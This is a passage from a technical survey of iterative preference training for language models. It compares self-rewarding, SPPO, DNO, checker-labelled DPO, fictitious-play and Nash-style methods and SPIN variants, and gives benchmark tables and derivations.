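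It may seem odd that a model can learn anything from its own grades. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyses a simplified case in which the score is the log-probability that the checkpoint gives to its own answer, $r_t(x,y) = \log \pi_t(y|x)$. If that reward goes into the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, with the checkpoint as the reference model, the result is

$$\pi_{t+1}(y|x) \;\propto\; \pi_t(y|x)^{\,1+1/\beta}$$

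Each round makes likely answers more likely. If a prompt has two possible answers with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, and β = 1, the first answer's probability rises to 0.69 after one round and 0.84 after two (own calculation). The model gives its most likely answer more consistently but gains no new knowledge, so the training helps only when that answer is usually the better one. A judge that reads the answer and applies a rubric can do more, because recognizing a good answer is often easier than writing one.

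In self-rewarding training, the new pairs train the model to write answers but not to judge them. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) adds pairs of judgments. Researchers at Meta, Berkeley and New York University started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which they first trained on the same kind of grading data, and ran four rounds with 5,000 prompts each. The model wrote seven answers to each prompt and graded each answer 11 times. For the answer whose grades varied most, the model acted as a "meta-judge" and compared its judgments two at a time, in both orders. The researchers converted the results into Elo scores, the rating system used in chess, and paired the best judgment with the worst. They trained the model on both kinds of pairs in rounds 1 and 2, and on pairs of answers only in rounds 3 and 4.

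| Score, % | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled: self-rewarding | 25.5 | 26.9 | 30.4 | 34.9 | 35.5 |
| AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled: meta-rewarding | 25.5 | 27.9 | 32.7 | 35.5 | 39.4 |
| Arena-Hard: self-rewarding | 24.2 | 23.2 | 26.3 | 28.2 | 27.3 |
| Arena-Hard: meta-rewarding | 24.2 | 25.1 | 27.4 | 27.6 | 29.1 |

Both versions included a rule against choosing long answers, and both improved a good deal. The evidence that judge training caused the gap between them is weaker. The final gap on Arena-Hard is within the margin of error. Most of the gap on AlpacaEval 2 opened in round 4, when the two judges were nearly equal. The checkpoint that labelled that round's answers agreed with GPT-4 on 63.4% of its own best-and-worst pairs with judge training, and on 61.1% without it. Judge training was also flawed by then,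 because after round 1 the meta-judge almost always chose the assessment that gave the higher grade.

The procedure takes a lot of compute. Grading requires 77 assessments per prompt, or 385,000 per round, and comparing 11 assessments in both orders requires as many as 110 more texts per prompt (own calculations).

### An outside model as judge

A separate judge does not change as the policy trains, and it can contribute knowledge that the policy lacks. In the simplest version, Guo and colleagues' online AI feedback, the policy writes two answers to each prompt in a small batch, a language model picks the better one, and a DPO-style update follows immediately. The reference model stays fixed throughout. Each prompt needs only two answers and one comparison, but the judge must run throughout training. Tsai and colleagues tried online DPO on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, and the resulting model scored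 29.9% on AlpacaEval 2, slightly below the starting model's 31.7%. They had tuned only the learning rate and draw no conclusion from the result.

Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, used PairRM as the judge, a model with only 0.4 billion parameters that reads two answers and estimates the probability that the first is better. In each of three rounds, the checkpoint wrote five answers to each of about 20,000 new prompts, and PairRM compared the answers to each prompt with one another. Training used the answers with the highest and lowest average scores for each prompt.

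Their method, SPPO, replaces the DPO loss. It comes from the theory of two-player games and seeks an equilibrium, a policy that no other policy beats on average, which can exist even if preferences run in circles. In the ideal update, an answer becomes more probable the more often it beats the current policy's answers:

$$\pi_{t+1}(y|x) = \frac{\pi_t(y|x)\, \exp\!\big(\eta\, P(y \succ \pi_t|x)\big)}{Z(x)}$$

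Here $P(y \succ \pi_t|x)$ is the answer's win rate against the checkpoint, and η sets the size of the step. Where DPO cancels the sum $Z(x)$ by subtraction, Wu and colleagues take logarithms, replace $\log Z(x)$ with the constant η/2 and fit each answer separately with a squared loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SPPO}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y|x)}{\pi_t(y|x)} - \eta\Big(\hat P(y) - \tfrac{1}{2}\Big)\right)^{2}\right]$$

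$\hat P(y)$ is the answer's average win probability against all five samples, counting the comparison with itself as one half. If an answer wins half the time, the loss leaves its probability unchanged. Better answers should become more probable and worse ones less. DPO controls only how probable the two answers are relative to each other.

In practice SPPO does not come close to the ideal update. The experiments used η = 1,000. Among five samples, an answer that always wins has $\hat P = 0.9$, so the loss aims to raise its log-probability by 400. But an answer with a log-probability of −50 can rise by at most 50 before its probability reaches 1. The loss therefore pushes on each answer with an almost constant strength, proportional to $\hat P - \tfrac{1}{2}$ (own calculation). This is close to a policy gradient, a basic form of reinforcement learning that raises each answer's log-probability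 in proportion to its reward, and Wu and colleagues note the connection. The constant η/2 is also an approximation. It is correct if every preference is a coin flip, but their appendix shows that the value would be close to η for clearly ranked answers.

*Direct Nash Optimization* has a similar theory, but its practical version uses the ordinary DPO loss and a much stronger judge. Rosset and colleagues had GPT-4-Turbo score six answers in a single query, five from the policy and one from GPT-4-Turbo itself, each on a scale from 0 to 6. Tsai and colleagues repeated the procedure with GPT-4o and with open models as judges. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2. The first four rows use GPT-4-Turbo as judge and opponent and the last four use GPT-4o, so the two groups are not comparable.

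| Starting model and method | Judge in training | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2, SPPO | PairRM | 17.1 | 24.8 | 26.9 | 28.5 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2, iterative DPO | PairRM | 17.1 | 23.8 | 24.2 | 22.3 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2, iterative IPO | PairRM | 17.1 | 23.8 | 21.1 | 20.1 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, SPPO | PairRM | 22.9 | 31.7 | 35.2 | 38.8 |
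| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, DNO | GPT-4o | 31.7 | 39.0 | 41.6 | 45.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, DNO | Llama 3.1 70B | 31.7 | 37.4 | 40.0 | 40.1 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1, DNO | GPT-4o | 6.8 | 9.9 | 13.6 | 18.4 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1, DNO | Mistral Large | 6.8 | 16.4 | 14.3 | 16.3 |

IPO, in the third row, is another squared loss, which fits the margin between the two answers to a fixed target. SPPO kept improving while DPO and IPO peaked early, but its lead over DPO is smaller when compared with an earlier run by Snorkel AI. That run applied three rounds of DPO to the same Mistral model, with the same prompts and judge, and scored 26.4%. SPPO beat it by 2.1 points, compared with 6.2 points over Wu and colleagues' own DPO run. SPPO was better at preserving mathematical ability. GSM8K accuracy started at 41.9% and after three rounds was 42.7% with SPPO, 36.8% with Snorkel's DPO and 32.3%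 with Wu and colleagues' DPO.

A small outside judge can match self-judging with much less compute. SPPO, which uses an outside judge, raised Llama-3-8B-Instruct to 38.8% in three rounds, while meta-rewarding, which uses self-judging, raised the same model to 39.4% in four. A larger judge isn't always better. When the meta-rewarding team used a 34-billion-parameter reward model, Starling-RM-34B, to pick the pairs, the model reached only 24.6% after round 1, compared with 27.9% with self-judging. They suspect that the reward model favours long answers.

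DNO's largest run tested how much a strong judge can improve a small model. It used about 100,000 new prompts in each of six rounds, and GPT-4-Turbo both answered every prompt and graded the samples. The length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 started at 10.8%, dipped to 9.0% after round 1 and rose to 33.1% by round 6. MT-Bench peaked at 7.42 in round 2 and finished at 6.97, barely above its starting value of 6.88. AlpacaEval 2 also uses GPT-4-Turbo to pick winners, so some of the rise in win rate probably reflects a better fit to GPT-4-Turbo's preferences.

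The same caution applies to the results with GPT-4o, which wrote the teacher's answers, graded the candidates and judged the final test. With Llama 3.1 70B as the training judge instead, the Llama run kept 62% of the gain with GPT-4o as the opponent and 45% with an older GPT-4. With Mistral Large as the training judge, the Mistral run kept 82% of the gain against GPT-4o and matched the GPT-4o-labelled run against the older model. An open judge is workable, but Tsai and colleagues did not record which model wrote the teacher's answers in those runs. Those answers seem to matter a lot, since leaving them out was one of three changes that each lowered the score by 6 to 10 points in separate tests. DNO's results therefore don't show what a model can achieve from its own answers alone.

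### An automatic checker as judge

For a mathematics problem with a known result, a program can label answers with very little computation and few errors. Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024) did this with Llama-2-70b-chat in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*. The checkpoint wrote 30 solutions for each of about 7,500 training problems from GSM8K, and a program compared each final answer with the correct one. The team then paired correct solutions, as chosen answers, with incorrect ones, as rejected answers, using ten pairs per problem and producing 55,000 to 60,000 pairs per round. They added the dataset's own solution to the correct ones so that even a problem the model never solved had a chosen answer.

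Their loss adds a second term to DPO, which rewards a high probability for the chosen answer by itself:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} - \alpha\, \frac{\log \pi_\theta(y_w|x)}{|y_w|}$$

Here $|y_w|$ is the length of the chosen answer in tokens, and α was 1. The extra term is the SFT loss, and it prevents DPO from widening the margin while both answers become less probable. For a 100-token solution with β = 0.1, the gradient on the chosen answer's log-probability initially has magnitude 0.05 from DPO and 0.01 from the extra term. DPO's gradient shrinks as the margin grows but the extra term's does not, so the two are equal once the DPO weight has fallen from 0.5 to 0.1 (own calculation).

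| Test accuracy, % | Start | Plain DPO, one round | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 55.6 | 61.8 | 73.1 | 78.0 | 81.1 | 81.6 |
| ARC-Challenge (science questions) | 77.8 | 82.8 | 84.8 | 86.2 | 86.7 | – |
| MATH (competition problems) | 12.5 | 12.4 | 17.7 | 19.9 | 20.8 | – |

In the first round, the extra term added 11 points on GSM8K, 5 on MATH and 2 on ARC-Challenge. Rejected answers also helped. SFT on the correct solutions alone reached only 65.2% on GSM8K, partly because it also made the incorrect solutions more probable. To check whether later rounds helped only by supplying more data, Pang and colleagues ran one round with twice as many pairs. It reached 74.8%, compared with 78.0% after two ordinary rounds, so most of the second round's gain came from updating the model.

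Training changed which answers the model gave most often, as well as how often it gave them. A majority vote over 32 sampled solutions solved 70.7% of the GSM8K test problems before training and 88.7% after four rounds. If training had only made the model's most common answers more frequent, the accuracy of a single answer could have caught up with the vote's, but the vote itself would have improved little.

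A checker tests only the final answer, so it can mark a solution as correct even when the reasoning is faulty. The risk is largest on ARC-Challenge, where a random guess among four options is right a quarter of the time, yet accuracy still rose in every round. The main limitation is that a checker can grade mathematics and multiple-choice questions but not essays or advice. For those, a reward model or a language model is the practical choice, and self-judging is mostly useful when no suitable outside judge is available.

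### Which answers form a pair

When a judge scores the answers, the usual rule is to pair the best with the worst, because a wide gap makes a labelling error less likely. Sampling more answers widens the gap, but with diminishing returns. If the scores on a prompt follow a normal distribution, the expected distance between best and worst is 1.1 standard deviations with two answers, 2.1 with four, 2.3 with five, 2.7 with seven and 3.5 with 16 (own calculation). Tsai and colleagues varied the number of samples from one to seven, always adding the teacher's answer, and the win rate changed by at most 2.1 points, with no trend.

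Extra comparisons among the same samples also add little. SPPO reached 28.3% after three rounds when the win rate came from only the two answers in the pair, and 28.5% when it came from all five. Halving the number of samples is therefore an easy way to save computation.

DNO keeps every pair that passes a filter, so one prompt can yield several. The chosen answer must score at least 5 out of 6 and beat the rejected answer by at least two points, or one if the policy wrote the chosen answer. To test a minimum gap, Rosset and colleagues ran offline DPO on 63,000 existing pairs and then on the 42,000 with a clear difference in score. The smaller set gave a win rate of 11.6% and the full set 9.6%. That difference is only slightly larger than its standard error (own estimate). When Tsai and colleagues tried minimum gaps from one to five points, the win rate changed by no more than 2.4 percentage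 points. A moderate gap is a reasonable default because it saves training time without visibly lowering the win rate.

Teams also differ on whether each round needs new prompts. The SPPO, DNO and meta-rewarding runs used different prompts in each round to limit overfitting, and DNO mixed in up to 30% of the previous round's pairs to keep the model from repeating old mistakes. Pang and colleagues used the same problems every time and still saw gains in every round, although they suspect the gains shrank because the problems stayed the same. *AIPO* (2024) kept the total amount of data constant and divided it among more rounds. Performance improved, but answers grew longer. Its later experiments used 20,000 pairs per round.

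Rosset and colleagues tested whether training in rounds matters by pooling the pairs from all three DNO rounds, shuffling them and training the original model on them in one pass. This model's length-controlled win rate was 18.6%, compared with 22.6% for the model trained on the same pairs round by round. Pairs seem to help most when they come from the checkpoint being trained rather than a later one. The model trained in one pass scored higher on MT-Bench, 7.70 compared with 7.48, but that benchmark has only 80 questions.

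Prompt difficulty matters most when a checker labels the answers, because a prompt then yields a pair only if the samples include both a right and a wrong answer. A model that solves a problem with probability $p$ produces both in $n$ attempts with probability $1 - p^n - (1-p)^n$. At $p$ = 0.9, this is 34% for 4 attempts and 96% for 30. At $p$ = 0.99, it is only 26% even for 30 attempts (own calculation). Pairs therefore become scarcer as the model improves on the same prompts. In the ARC-Challenge run, the number of pairs fell from about 20,000 in round 1 to 11,000 in round 2 and 5,000 in round 3, even though Pang and colleagues raised the sampling temperature in round 3 to get more varied answers. Harder prompts would yield more pairs, as long as the model can solve some of them.

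### Compared with offline DPO

In Tsai and colleagues' experiments on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, DNO scored 39.0% after one round, compared with 37.0% for three epochs of offline DPO, and led by 8.3 points after the third round. Against an older GPT-4, offline DPO scored 66.4%, and DNO passed it only in round 3, with 70.2%. On Mistral 7B, DNO finished at 18.4% and offline DPO at 7.1%. These differences overstate the benefit of fresh answers because the offline pairs came from UltraFeedback's older answers, whereas DNO had GPT-4o's answers and ratings.

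The controlled comparison by Zhang and colleagues avoids that problem, because both methods learned from the same original pairs. There, offline training on a reward model's probabilities closed about half of the gap to iterative DPO, and the researchers developed the idea into a method called DP3O. If the reward model estimates that the chosen answer wins with probability $p$, the loss for a pair with margin $m$ is

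$$-p \log \sigma(m) - (1-p)\log \sigma(-m)$$

The full method blends this estimate with the original label. An ordinary DPO label corresponds to $p$ = 1, and the loss keeps falling as the margin widens. With $p$ = 0.7, the loss is lowest at a margin of 0.85 and rises beyond that (own calculation), so training on a doubtful pair stops widening the margin at that point.

DP3O performed about as well as iterative DPO on chat benchmarks and took about 42% less training time. A team that already has preference data for its own model could sensibly try DP3O before repeated generation. However, its pairs stay fixed, so they cannot include mistakes the policy starts making during training.

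### Compared with reinforcement learning

The main alternative for tasks with a checker is GRPO (group relative policy optimization). It samples a group of answers to each prompt from the current policy and makes each answer more or less probable according to how its reward compares with the group's average. It needs no pairs, but it generates new answers throughout training.

Several rounds of DPO can come close to reinforcement learning on mathematics. Tu and colleagues (2025) used this approach to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open mathematics model, and reached an average of 48.2 on five benchmarks, where the reinforcement learning baselines ranged from 47.0 to 48.8. *Enhancing Language Model Reasoning with Structured Multi-Level Modeling* (2026) reports that GRPO was less efficient than iterative Step-DPO, a related method that applies preferences to individual reasoning steps, in tests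 with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. The computation needed to generate long solutions also limited GRPO's use on larger models. The researchers found Step-DPO easier to implement and control, though they were assessing their own method.

*Is it RL or Data?* (2026) gives a reason to expect GRPO to keep an advantage over runs with only a few rounds. It compared GRPO with rejection-sampling fine-tuning, which is SFT on the model's own correct solutions. Three rounds of this fine-tuning scored 3.2 percentage points higher than one round, and GRPO scored 7.7 points higher than three rounds. Sampling from an improving model thus accounted for about 30% of GRPO's lead over one round. The other 70% combines the effects of several differences, including GRPO's use of failed solutions, a larger learning rate, more samples and 300 refreshes of the answers instead of three.

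The study did not include DPO, which already learns from failed solutions. A DPO run can also refresh its answers more often, and Lanchantin and colleagues found that refreshing them every ten updates worked about as well as refreshing them at every update. A team that prefers DPO for its simplicity can therefore probably close part of the remaining gap with shorter rounds. GRPO still needs prompts of suitable difficulty, because a group whose answers all earn the same reward contributes nothing to the update.

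## Choosing which earlier checkpoint supplies the rejected answers

In most of the methods described so far, the rejected answers come from the latest checkpoint. A developer can instead sample them from the last two checkpoints, from every past checkpoint in equal shares, or from the model that the run started from. Older answers are usually worse, so the preferred and rejected answers in a pair stay clearly different. But the older answers contain mistakes that the current model may no longer make.

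### Why chosen and rejected answers grow alike

As a model improves, its worst answer to a prompt tends to move closer to its best. Wang, Wang and colleagues measured this in a self-rewarding run on Llama 3.1 8B, in which the model wrote and graded both answers. They used GPT-4o-mini as the same outside judge for the pairs from every round. Over four rounds, the gap between the chosen and rejected scores shrank ninefold. The model's last-layer features for the two answers also became more similar.

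Wang, Wang and colleagues connect this to the DPO gradient, which multiplies a bounded weight by the difference between two gradient vectors. Let $h_w$ and $h_l$ be the model's internal representations of the chosen and rejected answers. Their theorem limits the size of that difference:

$$\big\|\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w|x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l|x)\big\| \;\le\; C\,\|h_w - h_l\|$$

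The constant $C$ depends on the pair. The proof assumes that the gradient changes smoothly with the representation, so two nearby representations have nearly equal gradients. If the representations are identical, the update that raises one answer's probability cancels the update that lowers the other's, and the model learns nothing from the pair.

The theorem shows how learning could stall, but not when. The bound is only an upper limit, and $C$ can be large for two answers that look alike but differ in an important detail, such as one digit in a calculation. Smaller gradients also don't always produce smaller updates, because common optimizers such as Adam rescale each update by the recent size of the gradients. A more practical worry is that labelling errors make up a growing share of the signal as the real differences shrink.

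The self-rewarding run kept improving on AlpacaEval 2, but more slowly in later rounds. Its length-controlled win rate rose from 8.7% at the start to 13.3%, 17.0%, 17.5% and 19.9% in successive rounds. Its Arena-Hard and MT-Bench scores fell slightly in the last round.

Wang, Sun and colleagues attribute SPIN's unstable later rounds to cases where the model's answer is identical to the human one. The margin is then zero under every policy, so the loss is constant and any policy minimizes it. This argument holds for identical answers, but not for different answers drawn from the same distribution. In that case, SPIN's theory shows that the loss is lowest when the checkpoint stays unchanged. With a finite dataset, the model can still overfit chance differences between two equally good sets of answers.

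### Cyclic preferences and fictitious play

Another reason to keep old opponents, from game theory, is that training against only the latest one can go in circles. *COMAL* (Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with three possible answers to a prompt. The judge prefers b to a 90% of the time, c to b 90% of the time, and a to c 80% of the time, so every answer loses to another one, as in rock-paper-scissors.

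Suppose each new model always gives the answer most likely to beat the previous model's. If the first model always answers a, the second might always answer b, the third c, and the fourth a again. Each model beats its predecessor at least 80% of the time, but after three rounds training has returned to the first model's behavior. A high win rate against the previous checkpoint is therefore weak evidence of progress when preferences can be cyclic.

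A judge that compares answers two at a time, such as the PairRM model in the SPPO experiments, can produce such cycles. A reward model that gives each answer a single number cannot, because if c scores higher than b and b scores higher than a, then c also scores higher than a.

In this example, the only safe policy is a mixture that gives a, b and c with probabilities of 4/11, 3/11 and 4/11. It wins half the time against any opponent, which makes it the game's equilibrium. In 1951, George Brown introduced fictitious play, a way to find such an equilibrium. In each round, a player gives the best reply to the average of the opponent's past play rather than to the latest move. Julia Robinson proved the same year that this average approaches equilibrium in any two-player zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss.

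Suppose a model starts with a and then always replies to the average of its own past answers. It gives b twice, then c five times, a six times, b six times and c ten times, and the runs keep getting longer. The table shows how hard the average is to beat (own calculation).

| Rounds played | Share of a, b and c so far, % | Win rate of the best reply to that average, % |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 33, 67, 0 | 66.7 |
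| 8 | 13, 25, 63 | 58.8 |
| 30 | 23, 27, 50 | 54.3 |
| 70 | 27, 27, 46 | 52.9 |
| Equilibrium | 36, 27, 36 | 50.0 |

The average becomes steadily harder to beat, but the latest model does not. It still gives a single answer in every round, and some other answer beats that answer at least 80% of the time. Replying to all past opponents is therefore not enough to make the final checkpoint good.

Fictitious play also converges slowly. In rock-paper-scissors, the best opponent's advantage shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{t}$ after $t$ rounds, so halving it takes four times as many rounds. Samuel Karlin conjectured in 1959 that fictitious play converges at least this fast in every zero-sum game. A counterexample from 2014 depended on how the players broke ties. Wang (2025), in *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play*, found a counterexample with no ties after the first move. Each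 player has ten actions, and the advantage shrinks only as $t^{-1/3}$.

In *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play*, Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono (2026) constructed, for every whole number $k \geq 2$, a game with $(k+1)^2-5$ actions in which fictitious play converges at a rate of $t^{-1/k}$. In their 20-action game, halving the advantage takes 16 times as many rounds (own calculation). A language model chooses among far more than 20 answers, and most runs last three to five rounds, so the convergence theorem is a weak reason to keep old checkpoints in practice.

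### What Nash-style methods guarantee

Methods that aim for equilibrium can take earlier opponents into account without sampling from them again. In SPPO, only the latest checkpoint writes answers. But if every round reaches its exact solution, applying the update $T$ times gives

$$\pi_{T+1}(y|x) \;\propto\; \pi_1(y|x)\,\exp\!\Big(\eta \sum_{t=1}^{T} P(y \succ \pi_t|x)\Big)$$

The sum is $T$ times the answer's average win rate against all policies so far. The new policy is therefore a smoothed best response to the whole history, as in smooth fictitious play. The model's weights retain this history because each round starts from the last checkpoint and also uses it as the reference model.

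Wu and colleagues prove that if every round solves its objective exactly and η is proportional to $1/\sqrt{T}$, the best opponent's advantage over the average of all these policies shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$. To deploy that average, a developer would have to keep every checkpoint and choose one at random for each answer. Liu and colleagues knew of nobody who had done this with language models.

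Developers normally deploy the last policy, for which this guarantee does not hold. Let $\pi^*$ be an equilibrium that uses every answer, and let $u_t(y) = P(y \succ \pi_t) - \tfrac12$ be an answer's advantage over the current policy. The exact update then changes the distance from equilibrium by

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\|\pi_{t+1}) - \mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\|\pi_t) = \log \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_t}\big[e^{\eta u_t(y)}\big] - \eta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi^*}\big[u_t(y)\big]$$

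The last term is zero because every answer wins exactly half the time against such an equilibrium. The logarithm is at least η times the average of $u_t$ under the current policy, which is also zero because a policy ties with itself. The change is therefore never negative, and each exact round moves the policy further from equilibrium unless it is already there.

In Liu and colleagues' three-answer example, SPPO and iterative IPO circled the equilibrium, while iterative DPO jumped between policies that each gave a single answer almost every time. INPO (iterative Nash policy optimization) avoids this cycling by adding a KL penalty toward a fixed reference model. Its last policy converges to the equilibrium of the penalized game, but without the penalty, another policy may beat it more than half the time. *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (2025) proves that EGPO's last policy also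 converges to an equilibrium of this kind, with an error that shrinks by a constant factor at each step.

COMAL, the method of Liu and colleagues, solves the penalized game, makes the solution the new reference model, and repeats. The latest policy converges to the equilibrium of the original game. The proof assumes that each round is solved exactly and that the equilibrium gives some probability to every answer the SFT model could give.

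These methods were also tested on Qwen2-1.5B, a small open model, for up to 42 rounds. A pairwise judge labelled the training pairs and scored the final comparisons. Iterative IPO improved fastest at first but fell behind after about six rounds. INPO began to decline after about 30 rounds, and COMAL kept improving until about round 36. COMAL's best checkpoint won 55.9% of comparisons with IPO's best and 51.3% with INPO's best. By my estimate, the lead over INPO is within the margin of error for a test of about 800 prompts. The late declines may be due to overfitting rather than cycles, since the same prompts were reused every six rounds.

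### How older answers change SPIN's target

SPIN always labels the human answer as the winner, so it has no preference cycles. Older rejected answers are useful to SPIN mainly because they contrast more clearly with human ones, but they also change where training would end.

Let μ be the distribution that supplies the rejected answers. For any two answers, the logistic loss is lowest when the margin equals the log-odds that the first is the human one and the second the rejected one, rather than the other way round. With the last checkpoint as the reference model, exact training then gives (own derivation)

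$$\pi_{t+1}(y|x) \;\propto\; \pi_t(y|x)\left(\frac{\pi_{\text{data}}(y|x)}{\mu(y|x)}\right)^{1/\lambda}$$

If the latest checkpoint supplies the answers, μ equals $\pi_t$ and the formula is the one Chen and colleagues proved for SPIN. Other sources give different results. In the earlier example, people answer A with probability 0.8, the starting model answers A with probability 0.5, and λ = 2. The table shows the model's probability of answering A after each exact round (own calculation).

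| Source of the rejected answers | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest checkpoint | 0.667 | 0.739 | 0.771 | 0.786 |
| Last two, equally | 0.667 | 0.772 | 0.809 | 0.813 |
| All so far, including the initial model, equally | 0.667 | 0.772 | 0.833 | 0.869 |
| Initial model only | 0.667 | 0.800 | 0.889 | 0.941 |

When the latest checkpoint supplies the rejected answers, the model changes more slowly as it approaches the figure for human answers. Answers from older checkpoints move it there faster but keep pushing it in the same direction after it arrives. Using the last two checkpoints causes a slight overshoot that later rounds correct. If only the initial model is used, the push is equally strong in every round and never reverses, because the comparison doesn't account for what the model has learned since.

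This picture is idealized because real SPIN runs stop far short of the exact optimum. They may end before any overshoot appears, and a stronger push may be useful until then.

### Sampling from the last two checkpoints

SPIN already mixes rejected answers from the last two checkpoints. The published recipe does this by reusing the previous round's pairs, and the released code that Alami and colleagues examined also mixes the two. SPIN's developers describe the mixing as regularization, a restraint that keeps training stable.

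Alami and colleagues tested whether it helps to take rejected answers from the last two checkpoints instead of only the latest. They trained two versions of gemma-2b, a small open model from Google, on the same UltraChat data for three rounds. From round 2 on, each version had 100,000 pairs per round. They also weakly regularized both versions toward the base model. The table gives the average score on the Open LLM Leaderboard.

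| Source of the rejected answers | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last two checkpoints | 46.65 | 47.19 | 47.60 |
| Latest checkpoint | 46.63 | 46.57 | 46.69 |

Taking rejected answers from the mixture improved the model in every round, while taking them from the latest checkpoint alone produced almost no improvement after round 1. But the mixture's final lead was only 0.9 points, and more than half of that (own calculation) comes from GSM8K, where it scored 21.2% against 18.1%.

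Round 1 gives a rough idea of the noise. The two versions should have been equivalent then, because there were no earlier checkpoints to mix, yet their GSM8K scores differed by 1.1 points. The lead in round 3 is nearly three times as large, which makes a real benefit plausible. But this is only one comparison, on a 2-billion-parameter model in which only a small set of added weights was trained.

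The evidence for sampling from all past checkpoints is weaker. Alami and colleagues tested this method, which they call fictitious play, but report its MT-Bench results only as charts. Without the pull toward the base model, it improved SPIN's scores in writing, role-play and STEM. With the pull, the gains were smaller and reasoning became slightly worse. MT-Bench has only about ten questions per category, so a few answers can account for such changes.

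Their version samples only from checkpoints that the run has produced, not the base model, so in round 3 it uses the same two checkpoints as the two-checkpoint mixture. It starts reaching further back in round 4, when three checkpoints each supply a third of the rejected answers, so a short run can hardly test whether a longer history helps.

### Adding a comparison with the initial model

Wang, Sun and colleagues kept the latest checkpoint's answers and added the initial model's as a third element. Their method, T-SPIN, trains on triplets that consist of a human answer $y$, an answer $y'$ from the last checkpoint and an answer $y_0$ from the initial model:

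$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{T-SPIN}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\ell\!\left(\alpha \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y|x)}{\pi_\theta(y'|x)}\right) + \beta\,\ell\!\left(\alpha \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y'|x)}{\pi_\theta(y_0|x)}\right)\right]$$

Here ℓ is the logistic loss, and β sets the weight of the second comparison rather than the strength of a KL penalty. The last checkpoint's answer is the rejected one in the first comparison and the chosen one in the second. Even when that answer is as good as the human one, it should still be better than the initial model's, so the second comparison still provides a training signal. The experiments used α = 1 and β = 0.1, except in round 1, where β was 0 because the last checkpoint was the initial model.

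T-SPIN also removes the reference model from the loss, so we can't tell from its results alone which change helped. The researchers therefore ran a version without the second comparison. The table gives average scores over ten tasks for models trained from the same starting model, which scored 38.56.

| Version | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-SPIN | 39.75 | 42.56 | 42.79 | 43.23 | 43.47 |
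| Without the initial model's answers | 39.75 | 39.45 | 41.63 | 41.64 | 41.79 |

After five rounds, T-SPIN was 2.85 points ahead of SPIN. The initial model's answers account for 1.68 of these points, about three fifths, and the other changes to the loss account for the rest (own calculation). T-SPIN also scored higher than a model fine-tuned on 200,000 human answers, which scored 42.01, although T-SPIN used only 50,000.

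The initial model's answers helped most in round 2, when they added 3.1 points. Nearly all of that gain came from GSM8K and IFEval, a test of verifiable instructions, and the version without those answers did badly on both that round. By round 5, IFEval alone made up almost half of the remaining difference (own calculation). Including the initial model's answers seems to have steadied performance on these two tests more than it improved the model overall.

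The extra computation is small because SPIN-style training reuses the same prompts, so the initial model answers each prompt only once. Dropping the reference model also frees memory. However, T-SPIN labels the last checkpoint's answer as better than the initial model's on every prompt, without checking. If training has made an answer worse, the second comparison reinforces the worse answer.

### The initial model in self-rewarding training

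Wang, Wang and colleagues use a judge to avoid such automatic labels. In each round, the current checkpoint and the initial model each write seven answers to a prompt, and the current checkpoint scores all 14. The chosen answer is the highest-scoring of the current checkpoint's seven. The rejected answer is the lowest-scoring of all 14, so it does not always come from the initial model.

The full method adds a second step, which trains a temporary "future" model on these pairs and uses it to generate seven more answers. If the best of these scores higher than the chosen answer, it replaces that answer. The method then trains the current checkpoint again on the improved pairs. Each full round needs two training runs, and the researchers compared two full rounds with four ordinary ones.

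The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 for Llama 3.1 8B.

| Version | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain self-rewarding | 13.29 | 17.00 | 17.54 | 19.92 |
| With the initial model only | 14.35 | 20.96 | 24.75 | 25.73 |
| With the initial and future models | 20.48 or 24.08 | 27.94 | – | – |

Adding the initial model raised the final win rate by 5.8 points and the Arena-Hard score from 8.8 to 13.4. But this version also had twice as many answers to choose from. Picking the worst of 14 rather than the worst of seven widens the gap between chosen and rejected answers even if all the answers come from one model.

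Round 1 gives a rough estimate of the effect of the number of answers, because the current checkpoint was still the initial model and all 14 answers came from the same source. The lead was 1.1 points in that round and 4.0, 7.2 and 5.8 points in later rounds, so most of the benefit probably comes from the age of the answers rather than their number. A run with 14 answers from the current checkpoint in every round would be a better test.

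The paper reports 20.48% for round 1 of the full method in its main results, but 24.08% in its comparison of the method's components. The lower figure is probably correct, since it also appears in two appendix tables. The discrepancy affects the evidence for using the future model. After two training runs, the version with only the initial model had reached 20.96%, slightly above the lower figure and well below the higher one. After four runs, the version with the future model was 2.2 points ahead.

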